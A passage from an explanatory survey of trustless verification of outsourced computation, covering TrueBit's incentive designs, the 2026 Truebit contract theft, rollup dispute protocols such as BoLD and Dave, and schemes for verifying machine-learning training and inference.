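The Merkle tree and the opened leaf form a proof of independent execution, an idea that Koch and Reitwießner credit to Justin Drake. A worker that wants another to do its computing can hand over its secret string, but the other worker can then take the first worker's deposit. The first worker can instead ask for a copy of every state, but Koch and Reitwießner assume this costs more than computing the states.

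The proof's security is only a conjecture, and requiring the worker to open a single leaf is too weak a check. A worker who has received the answer from a friend could compute 1% of the states, invent the rest, and keep changing an invented leaf until the root selected a real one. This would take about 100 attempts of a few dozen hashes each. If the worker had to open 100 leaves, even one who knew half of the states would need about 10³⁰ attempts.

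Workers earn a steady fee, so they have less reason to pool their income, and clients can choose how much security to buy. Koch and Reitwießner calculate that an attacker with a sixth of the accounts controls both workers at most 2.8% of the time when there are two, and all of them less than 0.5% of the time when there are three. They conclude that three workers are about as safe as TrueBit's one worker and six verifiers. Three workers are less safe against larger attackers, as the table shows. It gives the chance that a false answer is accepted if everyone except the attacker is honest and no outsider checks.

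| Attacker's share | TrueBit with six verifiers | Two workers | Three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| One third | 1.8% | 11% | 3.7% |
| One half | 5% | 25% | 12.5% |

The redesign drops the regular reward for outside checking. Koch and Reitwießner acknowledge that pools could therefore be more dangerous than in TrueBit, especially if members copy a dishonest administrator without knowing it. They argue that a member who knows an answer is false will challenge it under another name to claim a bounty. But a lone challenger receives only half of the slashed deposits. With two workers, this only replaces the deposit that the member loses as a worker, so the challenge is profitable only if the client hires at least three. Workers also have to hash every state, which adds computation to each answer.

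Harz and Boman, in *The Scalability of Trustless Trust*, also object to the jackpot, because it tempts workers and verifiers to collude for the money without providing a correct answer. TrueBit's unpredictable draws limit this, but the concern is reasonable given the problem of discarded blocks. Harz and Boman propose paying randomly assigned workers and verifiers from the client's fee instead. Their scheme relies on a trusted arbiter and judge, and they tested it with a fixed rate of wrong answers instead of deriving one from the payments.

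In 2019, Teutsch and colleagues proposed adding a similar random selection to TrueBit alongside forced errors. The threat to challenge 100 times would then matter less, because the selected participants would share a fixed payment.

### What the company launched

TrueBit's developers, whose company now spells its name Truebit, launched a version on Ethereum's main network. The company also subsidised tasks for a limited time. Truebit's *Glossary* describes one worker per task and any number of verifiers, who split a "verifierTax" equally. It does not mention forced errors or jackpots.

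Equal shares give verifiers a steadier income, but they also reward anyone who signs up under several names. Underpriced tasks also remained a risk. Clients had the first right to solve their own tasks, and verifiers could set their software to ignore tasks that paid too little. A client could exploit this unless the program's owner set a high enough price.

The network wasn't open to anonymous strangers, although the 2017 paper had proposed that it should be. According to Truebit's *FAQ*, people who wanted to join had to request access and provide information about themselves. In its setup instructions, Truebit also told workers to buy a licence. The company had thus taken on one job of a trusted third party, establishing participants' identities.

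Truebit's *Overview* now calls this version a "first-generation verification protocol". It is still available, but Truebit's *Don't just trust, verify* encourages users to move to Truebit Verify. Truebit opened Verify for public testing in March 2025 and released it generally that November (Truebit, 2025). Verify runs customers' code and requests for outside data, and issues "certified transcripts" that record each step. A central hub coordinates the work, and the free plan allows up to two verifiers per request. The operators of the computers lock up TRU as a deposit and earn stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value. *Truebit Unchained* (Teutsch, Kattan and Sims, 2024) describes the underlying principle as making any machine that departs from its protocol leave evidence.

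### The theft of January 2026

On 8 January 2026 an attacker took about 8,535 ether, worth some $26 million, from the contract that sold TRU and bought it back. CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis* reconstructs how the contract priced new tokens. If S tokens existed and the contract held R ether, N more tokens cost

(100N²R + 200NSR) ÷ 25S².

The attacker asked for about 240 million tokens when only 162 million existed. They should have cost about 177,000 ether, or more than $500 million. The largest whole number Ethereum can store is just below 2²⁵⁶, and the numerator of the price formula came to slightly more than that. The contract used an old version of the programming language Solidity that doesn't check for such overflows, so the total wrapped around to a comparatively small number. After the division, the price was less than the smallest unit of ether, and the contract rounded it down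 to zero.

The attacker sold the free tokens back to the contract and repeated the process, taking nearly all of the recorded reserve. A second attacker took about $224,000 more. Halborn's *Explained* describes the contract as five years old and closed-source. Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* suggests that the closed source may have helped the flaw go unnoticed for so long. Truebit said it was working with law enforcement, but Coinspeaker's *TRU Price Crash* reported soon after the theft that the company had not confirmed any plan to recover the money or reimburse users.

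The theft exploited the contract that handled the money. It didn't involve a false answer or a missed check, so it didn't test the checking scheme. But deposits and jackpots are also held in contracts, where a single bug can let a thief take everyone's money even if they all compute honestly.

Deposits can also stop deterring cheating, even if nobody steals them, when the token they are held in loses its value. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reported such a crash. The worker in the earlier example had a reward of 12, a computing cost of 10, a deposit of 988 and an even chance of guessing right, and an audit rate of 2% was enough to keep it honest. If its deposit were in TRU and its reward in stablecoins, the crash would leave the two worth about 13 together, and even auditing every task would no longer deter guessing.

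An attacker could also have used free tokens to gain control of the checking. On a network open to anyone, an attacker who deposited the first 240 million tokens instead of selling them would have held at least 60% of all deposits. In the example with six verifiers per task, at least 9% of false answers would then have been accepted. Koch and Reitwießner had listed the absence of a native token as one of the advantages of their redesign.

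## What have blockchain rollups shown about dispute systems in use?

Optimistic rollups use refereed disputes to protect billions of dollars. Arbitrum's guide to the economics of its disputes explains how the system works on Arbitrum One, one of the two largest rollups.

1. The rollup executes users' transactions on its own machines and publishes them on Ethereum in compressed batches, so anyone can repeat the computation.
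2. About once an hour, a worker, known as a proposer, posts a claim about the result. The worker backs it with a deposit, or bond, of 3,600 ether.
3. For about seven days, anyone who disagrees can post a rival claim with a deposit of the same size.
4. If nobody does, a contract on Ethereum accepts the claim and releases the withdrawals it covers.
5. If someone does, the two sides settle the dispute by bisection, with the contract as referee. The side with the false claim loses its deposit.

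A dispute that starts at the last moment can delay a claim, and with it everyone's withdrawals, by another seven days. Arbitrum therefore based the deposit on the harm of such a delay. In October 2024 its bridge, the contract that holds users' assets on Ethereum, contained about $3.4 billion. A week's interest on that at 5% a year is about $3.3 million, while the deposit of 3,600 ether was worth about $9.2 million.

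### Who can challenge, and who does

According to Arbitrum, Arbitrum One has let anyone post and dispute claims since 12 February 2025, when it adopted a dispute protocol called BoLD. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Base, the largest rollup, is also open to anyone. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* lists Base, Optimism, Unichain and Ink among the networks that have joined Arbitrum One at Stage 1. This grade comes from the analytics site L2BEAT, which rates rollups by how little users have to trust their operators.

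L2BEAT gave these values for the three largest optimistic rollups on 24 October 2026.

| Rollup | Total value | Held by the rollup's own bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $14.94 billion | $2.73 billion |
| Arbitrum One | $10.11 billion | $3.31 billion |
| OP Mainnet (Optimism) | $1.77 billion | $1.14 billion |

Together they held 87% of the $30.9 billion on all rollups. The last column better measures what the disputes protect, because a false claim can directly release only the assets in the rollup's own bridge. The other assets are tokens issued on the rollup itself or brought in through other companies' bridges.

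Few of the people watching Arbitrum could afford the deposit to post a claim alone, even though they are allowed to challenge. Anchuri and colleagues put the deposit at about $9.8 million, which costs $56 an hour in lost interest at 5% a year. Renting a computer to watch the rollup costs only about $1 an hour, and every Arbitrum node watches by default. Arbitrum provides a contract that lets strangers pool their money for a deposit.

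The rollup needs only one active worker. Arbitrum expected the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, to run one with the community's money. It also proposed paying other active workers a fee of roughly 3% to 4% of their deposit a year. This fee would compensate them for locking up capital, not for checking. Workers must prove their identity to the Foundation to receive it. Paying for checking is harder, because one operator can register many accounts while running the computation once. Anchuri and colleagues studied one scheme that pays for checking. They calculate that Arbitrum One could sustain only two independent operators with one account each, assuming the scheme's standard settings and a reward pool that never shrinks as accounts join.

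### What a lack of disputes can show

The value at stake in rollups is much better documented than the number of real disputes. Lee observes in work on attention tests that verifiers leave little or no trace on the blockchain when every claim is correct. A rollup with no disputes may therefore have many careful verifiers or none.

A period without false claims is weak evidence that a rollup deters cheating. Between BoLD's launch and 24 October 2026, workers on Arbitrum One would have posted about 15,000 hourly claims. Even if all were correct, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of false claims is below about one in 5,000, or one every seven months. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with 12 verifiers, who pay a fine if they miss an error that others catch, about 3.4 claims per million are false, or one every 33 years at an hourly pace. A rollup where cheating sometimes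 pays could therefore run for decades without a false claim. The 95% confidence limit also depends on claims being independent, but a thief would wait for the most profitable moment.

If a rollup has had few or no disputes, that is evidence that no large theft has succeeded, because anyone can recompute the published transactions and users would soon notice if the bridge ran short of money. But it is little evidence that the honest side could see a dispute through against a rich opponent.

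### Opponents with many accounts

The bisection argument guarantees that an honest party wins any single dispute. An attacker with many accounts can still try to delay the result or exhaust the honest side's money.

Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe a delay attack on Arbitrum's original protocol, which allowed each participant only one dispute at a time. The attacker posts a false claim from one account and uses the others to support the correct claim. Those accounts then challenge the false claim one by one and lose on purpose, as slowly as the rules allow. Each dispute can take two challenge periods, since each side can let its clock run down. An attacker with ten accounts could delay the result by about 20 weeks. For this reason, Arbitrum originally admitted only just over ten approved parties with well-known reputations.

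Running all the disputes at once removes the delay but multiplies the work. If five honest participants each face 20 attackers, they must fight 100 disputes and pay for them all at the same time. They can't leave the disputes to one of them, because they don't know which of their apparent allies would lose on purpose.

### BoLD

BoLD solves the problem of false allies by requiring the worker to use a Merkle root to commit to the whole history of the computation, not just the final state. Every bisection move must include a proof that it matches this root. A supporter of the correct claim can no longer misrepresent it, so anyone can continue its defence, and the honest side needs only one deposit for its main claim.

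All disputes run in parallel. Each claim has a timer that runs only while no rival has answered it, and the protocol combines these timers to decide the winner. The honest side can answer every false claim straight away, so the dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims there are.

BoLD's weakness is that the honest side's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. A dispute on Arbitrum One can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, and hashing the state after each one would take too long, so BoLD narrows the disagreement at three levels, from whole blocks to large groups of steps and then to single steps. Participants need further deposits of 555 and 79 ether at the two finer levels. An attacker who makes several deposits at one level can force the honest side to make as many at the next level down. The deposits shrink by a factor of about seven from each level to the next to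 keep this expensive for the attacker.

With these amounts, and very high Ethereum fees, Arbitrum calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 the honest side spends. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would require a deposit of about a million ether to open a challenge. The honest side eventually gets its deposits back, but it must have the money up front. If an attacker were willing to risk as much as the bridge holds, $3.31 billion, the honest side would need about $512 million to counter the attack.

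### Dave

The protocol in *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), developed at the rollup company Cartesi, trades longer disputes for a much lower cost to the honest side. It also makes each claim commit to the whole history, but it arranges the claims in a tournament.

In each round, Dave sorts the claims into small groups and matches each claim against every other claim in its group. With groups of eight, the honest side never has more than seven matches at once, while most of the attacker's claims are matched against each other. Dave demotes any claim that fails to win its group and eliminates it after a set number of demotions.

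The demotions protect an honest claim whose supporters can't get their messages onto Ethereum. Dave is designed for an attacker who can block these messages for at most a week in total. If each match allows for 24 hours of blocking, the attacker must use 24 hours of that week each time it makes the honest claim lose a round. Dave eliminates a claim after seven demotions, so the honest claim survives unless the attacker can block messages for the full week. Earlier designs allowed for a week of blocking in every match, which made tournaments very slow.

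The table compares the two protocols, using Dave's results for groups of eight.

| | BoLD | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Longest dispute with 16 false claims | 7 days | 17 days |
| The same, with a full week of blocking | 14 days | 29 days |
| Longest dispute with a million false claims | 7 days | 26 days |
| The same, with a full week of blocking | 14 days | 43 days |
| Deposits | 3,600 ether, plus 555 and 79 for finer disputes | Meant to be cheap enough for individuals |
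| Honest side's cost | $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends | Grows with the logarithm of the attacker's losses |

Nehab and colleagues say a dispute takes two to five weeks, but by their own figures it would take more than six if the attacker made a million false claims and used its full week of blocking. Even then, the honest side would play only a few hundred matches. But comparing the protocols by the number of false claims is unfair to BoLD, because just 16 false claims there would tie up about $157 million.

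Under BoLD, the honest side's cost is 15.5% of the attacker's. One analysis gives this ratio as 13.4%, but that figure is the honest side's share of what both sides spend. The same analysis gives 51% for Optimism's protocol, which requires a deposit for every move. If that figure was calculated the same way, the honest side there has to spend about as much as the attacker.

A very rich attacker could exhaust the honest side under BoLD and take everything in the bridge, while under Dave the extra money would mostly buy more delay. Both assessments come from interested parties. Alvarez and colleagues, for example, work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. Their warning that a Cartesi dispute could last 27 weeks concerns PRT, the protocol that Dave was designed to improve on. Cartesi's designs have also been used far less with real money. L2BEAT lists a Cartesi test rollup, named after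 PRT, that held about $1,000 in October 2026.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes another way to prevent exhaustion in systems that move bitcoin between blockchains. An honest party fights a few disputes in the first round and uses the deposits it wins to pay for more in the next. If the party starts with one dispute and doubles the number each round, it can defeat 1,000 opponents in ten rounds without raising more capital.

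### Cheats who win back their deposits

Large deposits deter false claims only if the cheat loses them. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) examines rollups that give most of a cheat's deposit to whoever wins the first dispute to finish. When an honest verifier challenges a false claim, the cheat can start a second dispute from another of its own accounts and make it finish first. If the deposit is 100 and the winner receives 90% of it, the cheat loses only 10, and the honest verifier gets nothing for its work.

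A cheat without a second account could hold an auction instead. It promises to let the highest bidder win first, and backs the promise with a deposit. Verifiers who lose the race would receive nothing, so they will bid almost the whole reward. Let D be the deposit at risk, α the share that goes to the winner, n the number of bidders and μ the range over which their valuations of the reward vary. The winning bidder pays the second-highest bid, so the cheat's expected loss is

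(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

With D = 100, α = 0.9, μ = 2 and four bidders, the cheater loses 10.8. More bidders or a larger reward would reduce that loss further, although both are meant to make a rollup safer.

The auction may attract fewer bidders than Lee suggests. In this example, the winner gains 0.4 on average before fees, and Lee assumes that verifiers will take part if the fee is lower than that. But each bidder has a one in four chance of winning, so the expected gain from bidding is only 0.1 before fees. The attack with a second account doesn't have this limitation.

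Lee proposes two remedies. The contract could hold the reward until every dispute over the claim has ended, so that finishing first brings no advantage. It could also have verifiers commit to their challenges in secret and reveal them later, which prevents a cheat from reacting to an honest challenge but requires extra transactions.

As a simpler defence, Arbitrum proposes to pay honest challengers only 1% of what the attacker loses and send the rest to an account controlled by the community that governs the network. A cheat who challenged its own claim could then recover at most 36 ether of its 3,600 ether deposit. But the smaller bounty also gives verifiers less reason to check claims. 36 ether is worth about $98,000, so if checking each claim costs $1, a verifier who cared only about the bounty would break even with one false claim in 98,000, or one every 11 years. If the bounty were the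 whole deposit, the verifier would break even with one false claim every 1,100 years.

### Paying to keep challenges off the chain

An honest challenger can also lose by missing its deadlines. The usual reason for a seven-day challenge window is that attackers who control enough of Ethereum could block transactions completely. Rollup designers assume that within a week, Ethereum's users would notice and switch to a version of the blockchain without the attackers.

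Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, study a cheaper attack, in which the attacker bribes whoever produces each block to leave out the challenger's messages. Suppose the window contains T blocks and the challenger must get N messages through, at most one per block. In each block, the challenger offers a fee, and the attacker can exclude the message by paying at least as much. If the challenger has a budget of M, its best plan is to offer M/N every time. The attacker can let N − 1 messages through, but it has to match the offer in all the other blocks. It can therefore win only if its budget A satisfies

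A ≥ M(T − N + 1)/N.

A week has about 50,000 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes up to about 60 messages. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, the challenger needs $12 million, or $200,000 per message. The challenger needs less because it only has to get its messages into about 60 blocks, while the attacker must pay in nearly all of them. If the window were one day instead of a week, the challenger would need $84 million.

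Two things could reduce the amount of money the challenger needs. About 2% of Ethereum's block producers use default software that ranks transactions by the fee per unit of computation. To keep a message out of one of their blocks, the attacker would have to fill almost the whole block, which would cost about 60 times the challenger's fee. This lowers the amount the challenger needs to $5.6 million. If Ethereum also let a committee of about 20 members add transactions to each block, the attacker would have to bribe every member, and the challenger would need less than $1 million.

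The $10 billion is also higher than the $3.31 billion in Arbitrum One's own bridge in October 2026. Using the lower figure reduces the basic requirement from $12 million to about $4 million. But Berger and colleagues consider only one dispute at a time. BoLD lets an attacker start several, which could increase the number of messages the challenger has to send.

### The cost of validity proofs

A rollup that uses validity proofs doesn't need a challenge period. Once Ethereum has checked a proof, users can withdraw their money without waiting for objections. According to L2BEAT, four such rollups (Starknet, Linea, ZKsync Era and Scroll) together held just under $1 billion in October 2026.

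Nehab and colleagues agree that validity proofs are better in theory, but they wrote in 2024 that proving a computation an ordinary laptop could handle comfortably would take a supercomputer. Proof systems have since become much faster. By late 2025, clusters of high-end graphics processors could prove nearly all Ethereum blocks within the 12 seconds between blocks. Proving still takes far more hardware than executing those blocks, which one ordinary computer can do.

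Proving even a narrow claim about a block's execution can cost about as much as running a node. Anchuri and colleagues priced a proof that a verifier knows about a million values from the execution of a block. Producing one for every block on Arbitrum One, at four blocks a second, costs $0.91 an hour, compared with about $1 for running the node. A validity rollup has to prove much more, namely that every step was correct.

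A rough calculation shows when validity proofs would be cheaper overall. Suppose ten independent verifiers watch a rollup the size of Arbitrum One, users withdraw 1% of the $3.31 billion in its bridge each week, and interest is 5% a year. The optimistic system then has these costs.

| Item | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Ten verifiers' nodes | $10 |
| Interest on one deposit of $9.8 million | $56 |
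| Interest that users lose while waiting a week | $189 |
| Total | $255 |

If executing the transactions costs $1 an hour, validity proofs are cheaper when they cost less than about 255 times as much as execution. This limit probably favors proofs too much, because the price of a node also includes storage and the provider's profit. Most of the saving would go to users, so an operator who ignored the cost of users' waiting would switch to proofs only if they cost less than 66 times as much as execution.

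Validity proofs prevent false results but not every kind of delay. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) examines attacks that exploit the way rollups charge for publishing data on Ethereum. If a rollup receives updates to Ethereum's data price 20 blocks late, a 10-ether attack can delay final confirmation 4 times as effectively on Scroll, and 21 times as effectively on ZKsync Era, as a direct attack on Ethereum. A long attack could empty the fund that pays for publishing data, or force the rollup to stop publishing.

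### Proofs only when someone objects

Hybrid systems such as Dave accept claims by default and require a validity proof only in a dispute. In Dave, bisection narrows the disagreement to a step containing many instructions, and one side then proves what that step should produce. Because the steps are large, participants can hash the state after each one without slowing the computation too much. Dave therefore needs only one level of bisection, and the honest side has to produce at most one short proof per match.

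Nehab and colleagues estimate that the same change would cut the honest side's cost under BoLD to 0.1% of the attacker's. But BoLD runs all its disputes at once, so the honest side would need enormous computing power to produce the proofs in time. Delphi Digital's *A Look at Dispute Resolution Protocols in Optimistic Rollups* also discusses a hybrid proving scheme from Fuel, another rollup developer.

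A hybrid could also skip bisection and prove the whole disputed computation. Suppose each claim covers an hour of transactions, which costs $1 to execute and $10,000 to prove. If only one claim in 100,000 led to a dispute, the average cost of proving would be 10 cents per claim, and the loser's deposit could cover it. One proof of the correct result would also defeat any number of false claims, so having many accounts would no longer help an attacker exhaust the honest side.

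Such a dispute might need only one message from the honest side instead of 60. By Berger and colleagues' formula, the challenger would need about $200,000, rather than $12 million, to overcome $10 billion in bribes during a week. With the original $12 million, a window of less than three hours, plus the time needed to produce the proof, would be enough to resist bribery. But rollups would still need the full week to guard against attackers who control Ethereum, and somebody would still have to check the claims and catch the false one.

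## Do these schemes work for machine learning?

Rollups can use refereed disputes because their programs give exactly the same result on every run. Machine-learning programs often don't, because they use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can follow its rounding rule correctly and still get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

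Real machines keep more digits, but the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most machine learning split long sums among many threads, and different chips split them differently. In tests for *EigenAI*, two Nvidia GPU models, the A100 and the H100, never produced identical results. Their scores for possible next words differed by about one part in ten million. That is enough to change a hash, and it can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, after which the rest of the text may differ.

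### Making every machine agree

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt refereed delegation to machine learning by fixing the order of operations. They estimate that a validity proof would take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. A dispute over training a model proceeds as follows.

1. Two workers train the model on the same data. Each saves regular checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state, and sends the referee their hashes.
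2. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The workers rerun the interval before it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated one training step.
3. Each worker sends a hash for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the workers disagree about the operation's type or inputs, the referee checks the client's program or the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about its output, the referee performs the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

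More checkpoints mean less rerunning but more storage. With 20 checkpoints at each level, each worker repeats about 5% of the training in a dispute, and with 100, about 1%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 20 copies of the parameters alone take 640 gigabytes. Adam, a common training method, also stores data twice the size of the parameters, bringing the total to about 1.9 terabytes.

The workers use RepOps, a software library that lets a GPU calculate different entries of a matrix product at the same time but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. *Verde* reports how much longer training and inference (running a trained model) take with RepOps.

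| Model and GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (an older GPU) | 218% | 374% |

With two workers, the client therefore pays for 3.2 to 9.5 times as much computing as one ordinary run. The real cost may be higher, because these tests compare RepOps with ordinary programs that also use 32-bit numbers. Large models usually run faster with 16-bit numbers and across many GPUs, neither of which RepOps supported when Arun and colleagues tested it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly objects that developers of decentralised AI have mostly shown that it is feasible without directly comparing its cost with that of centralised services.

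Like other forms of refereed delegation, Verde needs at least one honest worker, but Arun and colleagues leave the payments that would keep workers honest to future work. In *Verde Verification System In Production*, Gensyn, the company behind Verde, reports that Verde is in use in Judge, the company's prediction-market product, and outlines one approach to these payments. One worker does all the training and commits to its checkpoints, a blockchain picks one interval at random, and a second worker reruns only that interval.

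Suppose training costs 100 and has 100 intervals. A worker who fakes k intervals saves k but has a k% chance of losing its reward and deposit, so cheating isn't profitable if the reward and deposit total at least 100. The reward must be at least 100 anyway to cover the cost of the work, so no deposit is needed to deter a worker who only wants to skip work. But a worker who wants to plant a hidden flaw in the model may need to corrupt only one interval. To deter this worker, the reward and deposit must total about 100 times what the flaw is worth to it.

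### Rerunning on identical hardware

EigenAI gets repeatable results with less overhead by requiring the worker and everyone who checks the work to use the same GPU model and software versions. In 10,000 test runs on H100s, every result matched, and inference took only 1.8% longer than usual. Even on identical hardware, faulty memory caused some mismatches until the developers turned on error correction.

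The worker publishes an encrypted record of the request and answer, and anyone can then demand that a committee rerun the task before a deadline. The design assumes that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's deposits and that the published record stays available. Members rerun the task inside secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer, so users must also trust the enclave hardware. The decryption key is split among several holders, who could expose users' data if too many of them colluded.

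Under the voting rule, a worker loses its deposit unless two thirds of the committee confirm its answer, so just over a third of the members can punish an honest worker. If honest participants hold exactly two thirds of the deposits, a random committee of 30 has fewer than the required 20 honest members about 42% of the time. If they hold 80%, this falls to 2.6%.

Encryption also limits who can check for errors. An outsider who sees only hashes has to ask committee members to rerun the task. EigenAI proposes cheaper audits by a few members, but a worker who fails one loses the deposit only if someone then files a formal challenge.

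### Accepting results that are close together

*VeriLLM* lets workers use different hardware and measures how much the model's internal values differ between them. In one test, a Mac and an Nvidia RTX 5090 ran the same language model and agreed exactly on 1,240 of 3,584 values. When the Nvidia GPU ran a compressed version of the model, they agreed on only 29. A verifier can therefore detect a compressed model without requiring every value to match.

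Checking a language model's output also takes far fewer resources than producing it. The model generates text one piece at a time, but a verifier who already has the text can process it all in a single pass. VeriLLM estimates that a check takes about 1% of the resources needed for inference, although its timings for a 7-billion-parameter model suggest 2.6% (33 milliseconds against 1,278).

The game-theoretic proof uses a distance ρ and makes three assumptions.

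- Each verifier is honest with a probability slightly above one half, independently of the others.
- An honest result is almost always within ρ of the true value.
- A dishonest result is almost always more than 3ρ from the true value.

Two honest results are then at most 2ρ apart, and a dishonest one is more than 2ρ from any honest one. The system links results that are within 2ρ of each other and looks for a linked group containing results from more than half of the verifiers. It accepts the worker's answer if it is within 2ρ of any result in that group. As before, verifiers in the group earn 6 and the others lose 2.

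A small committee may have a dishonest majority by chance, so a rejected worker can pay 8 to appeal to a larger one. A worker who wins gets the 8 back and earns 6, one who loses ends up with −10, and one who doesn't appeal loses 2. If the chance of winning is s, an appeal pays when

6s − 10(1 − s) > −2,

which means s > 1/2. Honest workers should therefore appeal and cheats should not. By VeriLLM's formula, a 99% chance of a correct verdict takes 37 verifiers if 75% of them are honest, but 231 if only 60% are. Rewarding that many verifiers would cost hundreds, so the fee of 8 would cover very little of it.

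The thresholds chosen for real models caught 99.85% of the attacks tested but also rejected 1.9% of honest runs. That rejection rate fits poorly with the assumption that honest results almost never fall outside the limit.

### The profit in small deviations

The assumption about dishonest results is reasonable for workers who guess or run a very different model, but it does not cover a worker whose results stay just inside the tolerance. Suppose the full computation costs 10, and a less precise method costs 6 and always gives an acceptable answer. The worker saves 4 at no risk. In the audit condition from earlier, p(1 − q)(r + D) ≥ c, the probability q of passing without doing the full work is 1. The left side is therefore zero, and neither a larger deposit nor more frequent audits will help.

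Collusion can widen the tolerance further. Under VeriLLM's linking rule, if an honest verifier reports the exact value, a dishonest one can report a value 2ρ away and still join the group. The system will then accept a worker's answer that is 4ρ from the exact value, and each additional dishonest verifier in the chain can add another 2ρ.

Competition between workers does not remove the problem. In an example from Canetti and colleagues' work on refereed learning, two parties offer models to a client who can't detect differences in error smaller than η. Once a party's model has error η, the client will choose it at least half the time, so the party has little reason to improve it. If the client could instead compare the two errors by their ratio, even a tiny improvement could affect the client's choice.

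The protocol of Canetti and colleagues lets a client choose between two models with only one real experiment when each prediction is simply right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any ε above zero. But the competing parties may have to do work that grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with this guarantee can avoid that.

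### Choosing how much error to accept

In the game of coding, which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues survey, the client can choose the tolerance strategically. Several workers report a number, and honest reports are wrong by at most Δ in either direction. The client accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by no more than ηΔ, and uses the midpoint of those two as its answer. Workers earn money only if the client accepts.

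An adversary wants to be paid but also wants the answer to be wrong. It knows the true value but not the honest workers' errors. The client announces η first, and the adversary then decides how far its answer will be from the true value. In equilibrium, the client picks the η that gives the client the best result, given the adversary's best response.

One example has one honest worker and one adversary, with Δ = 1. The client's payoff is 25 times the probability of acceptance, minus the mean squared error. If η = 2, the strictest threshold that never rejects two honest workers, the adversary does best by reporting a number about 2.26 above or below the truth. The client accepts that report only when the honest worker's error is at least 0.26 in the same direction. The table compares this threshold with the client's best one, 6.75.

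| Threshold (η) | How far the adversary strays | Accepted | Mean squared error | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 37% | 2.10 | 7.2 |
| 6.75 | 6.14 | 81% | 10.07 | 10.1 |

With the higher threshold, the client gets an answer more than twice as often, but that answer is typically wrong by about 3.2, over five times an honest worker's typical error. If at least one worker is honest, an accepted answer can't be wrong by more than (η/2 + 1)Δ, which is about 4.4 here.

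This remains true when most workers are adversarial. Extra accounts don't help the adversary, because only the highest and lowest reports matter. If the adversary supplied both, the honest reports would lie between them and the midpoint would usually be closer to the truth. So the equilibrium is the same whether one honest worker faces one adversarial account or a hundred.

The result depends on how much the adversary wants to be paid. In another example, where the adversary cares less about acceptance, the client accepts nothing in equilibrium. The client also needs to know the adversary's preferences or learn them by trying different thresholds, and a patient adversary might mislead the client during these trials. The model ignores the cost of computing. Workers who all made the same guess would be paid, so the model has to assume that at least one worker is honest.

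### Training over many rounds

Gensyn warns that two workers who train a model separately may end up with very different results, because small differences can grow during training. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the client send out the current model in every round. Each worker returns a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model. If the gradients are close enough, the client combines them and updates the model. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged for that round.

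Loose thresholds are useful early in training, when gradients are large compared with the adversary's errors. In a test on a simple function with three variables, training with a fixed threshold of 60 progressed quickly but soon stalled, while training with a threshold of 10 started slowly but ended with a much smaller error. VISTA starts with a loose threshold and tightens it as the gradients shrink, keeping the expected squared error proportional to the squared size of the gradient. Once the threshold reaches its minimum of 2, VISTA makes smaller updates instead. It did better than every fixed threshold tested, including when training an image classifier with 11 million parameters.

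Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient is at most of order ln T/√T, which is essentially the standard rate for training with honest workers. The proof assumes that the client knows the size of each gradient in advance, but the algorithm estimates it from earlier rounds. The main experiments used one honest worker and one adversary.

The proof also assumes that the adversary considers only the current round and that the errors in accepted gradients average out to zero. An adversary who wants to plant a hidden flaw would push every update in the same direction. Over 1,000 rounds, random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 32, but errors of size 1 in the same direction add up to 1,000.

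### Checking a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives up some certainty to produce proofs in milliseconds instead of minutes. The worker uses a Merkle tree to commit to the values calculated at each stage of inference, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Campanelli and Gennaro's earlier protocol similarly followed a random path through a circuit.

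A single proof, like a random audit, may miss cheating, so the method suits clients who send many requests or can fine workers they catch.

The security argument assumes that models that behave differently also have clearly different internal values. Tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, supported this assumption, and several attempts to forge convincing values failed. The argument is weaker against a model that behaves almost like the promised one. Anchuri and colleagues also provide a refereed version for clients who can hire two competing servers. It identifies the correct output in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically.

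## What must still be trusted when there is no trusted third party?

A worker whose answer passes every check still needs to be paid. If the worker sends the answer first, the client can keep it without paying, and if the client pays first, the worker can take the money and send nothing. Computer scientists call a swap that rules out both outcomes a fair exchange.

### Why two strangers cannot safely swap an answer for money

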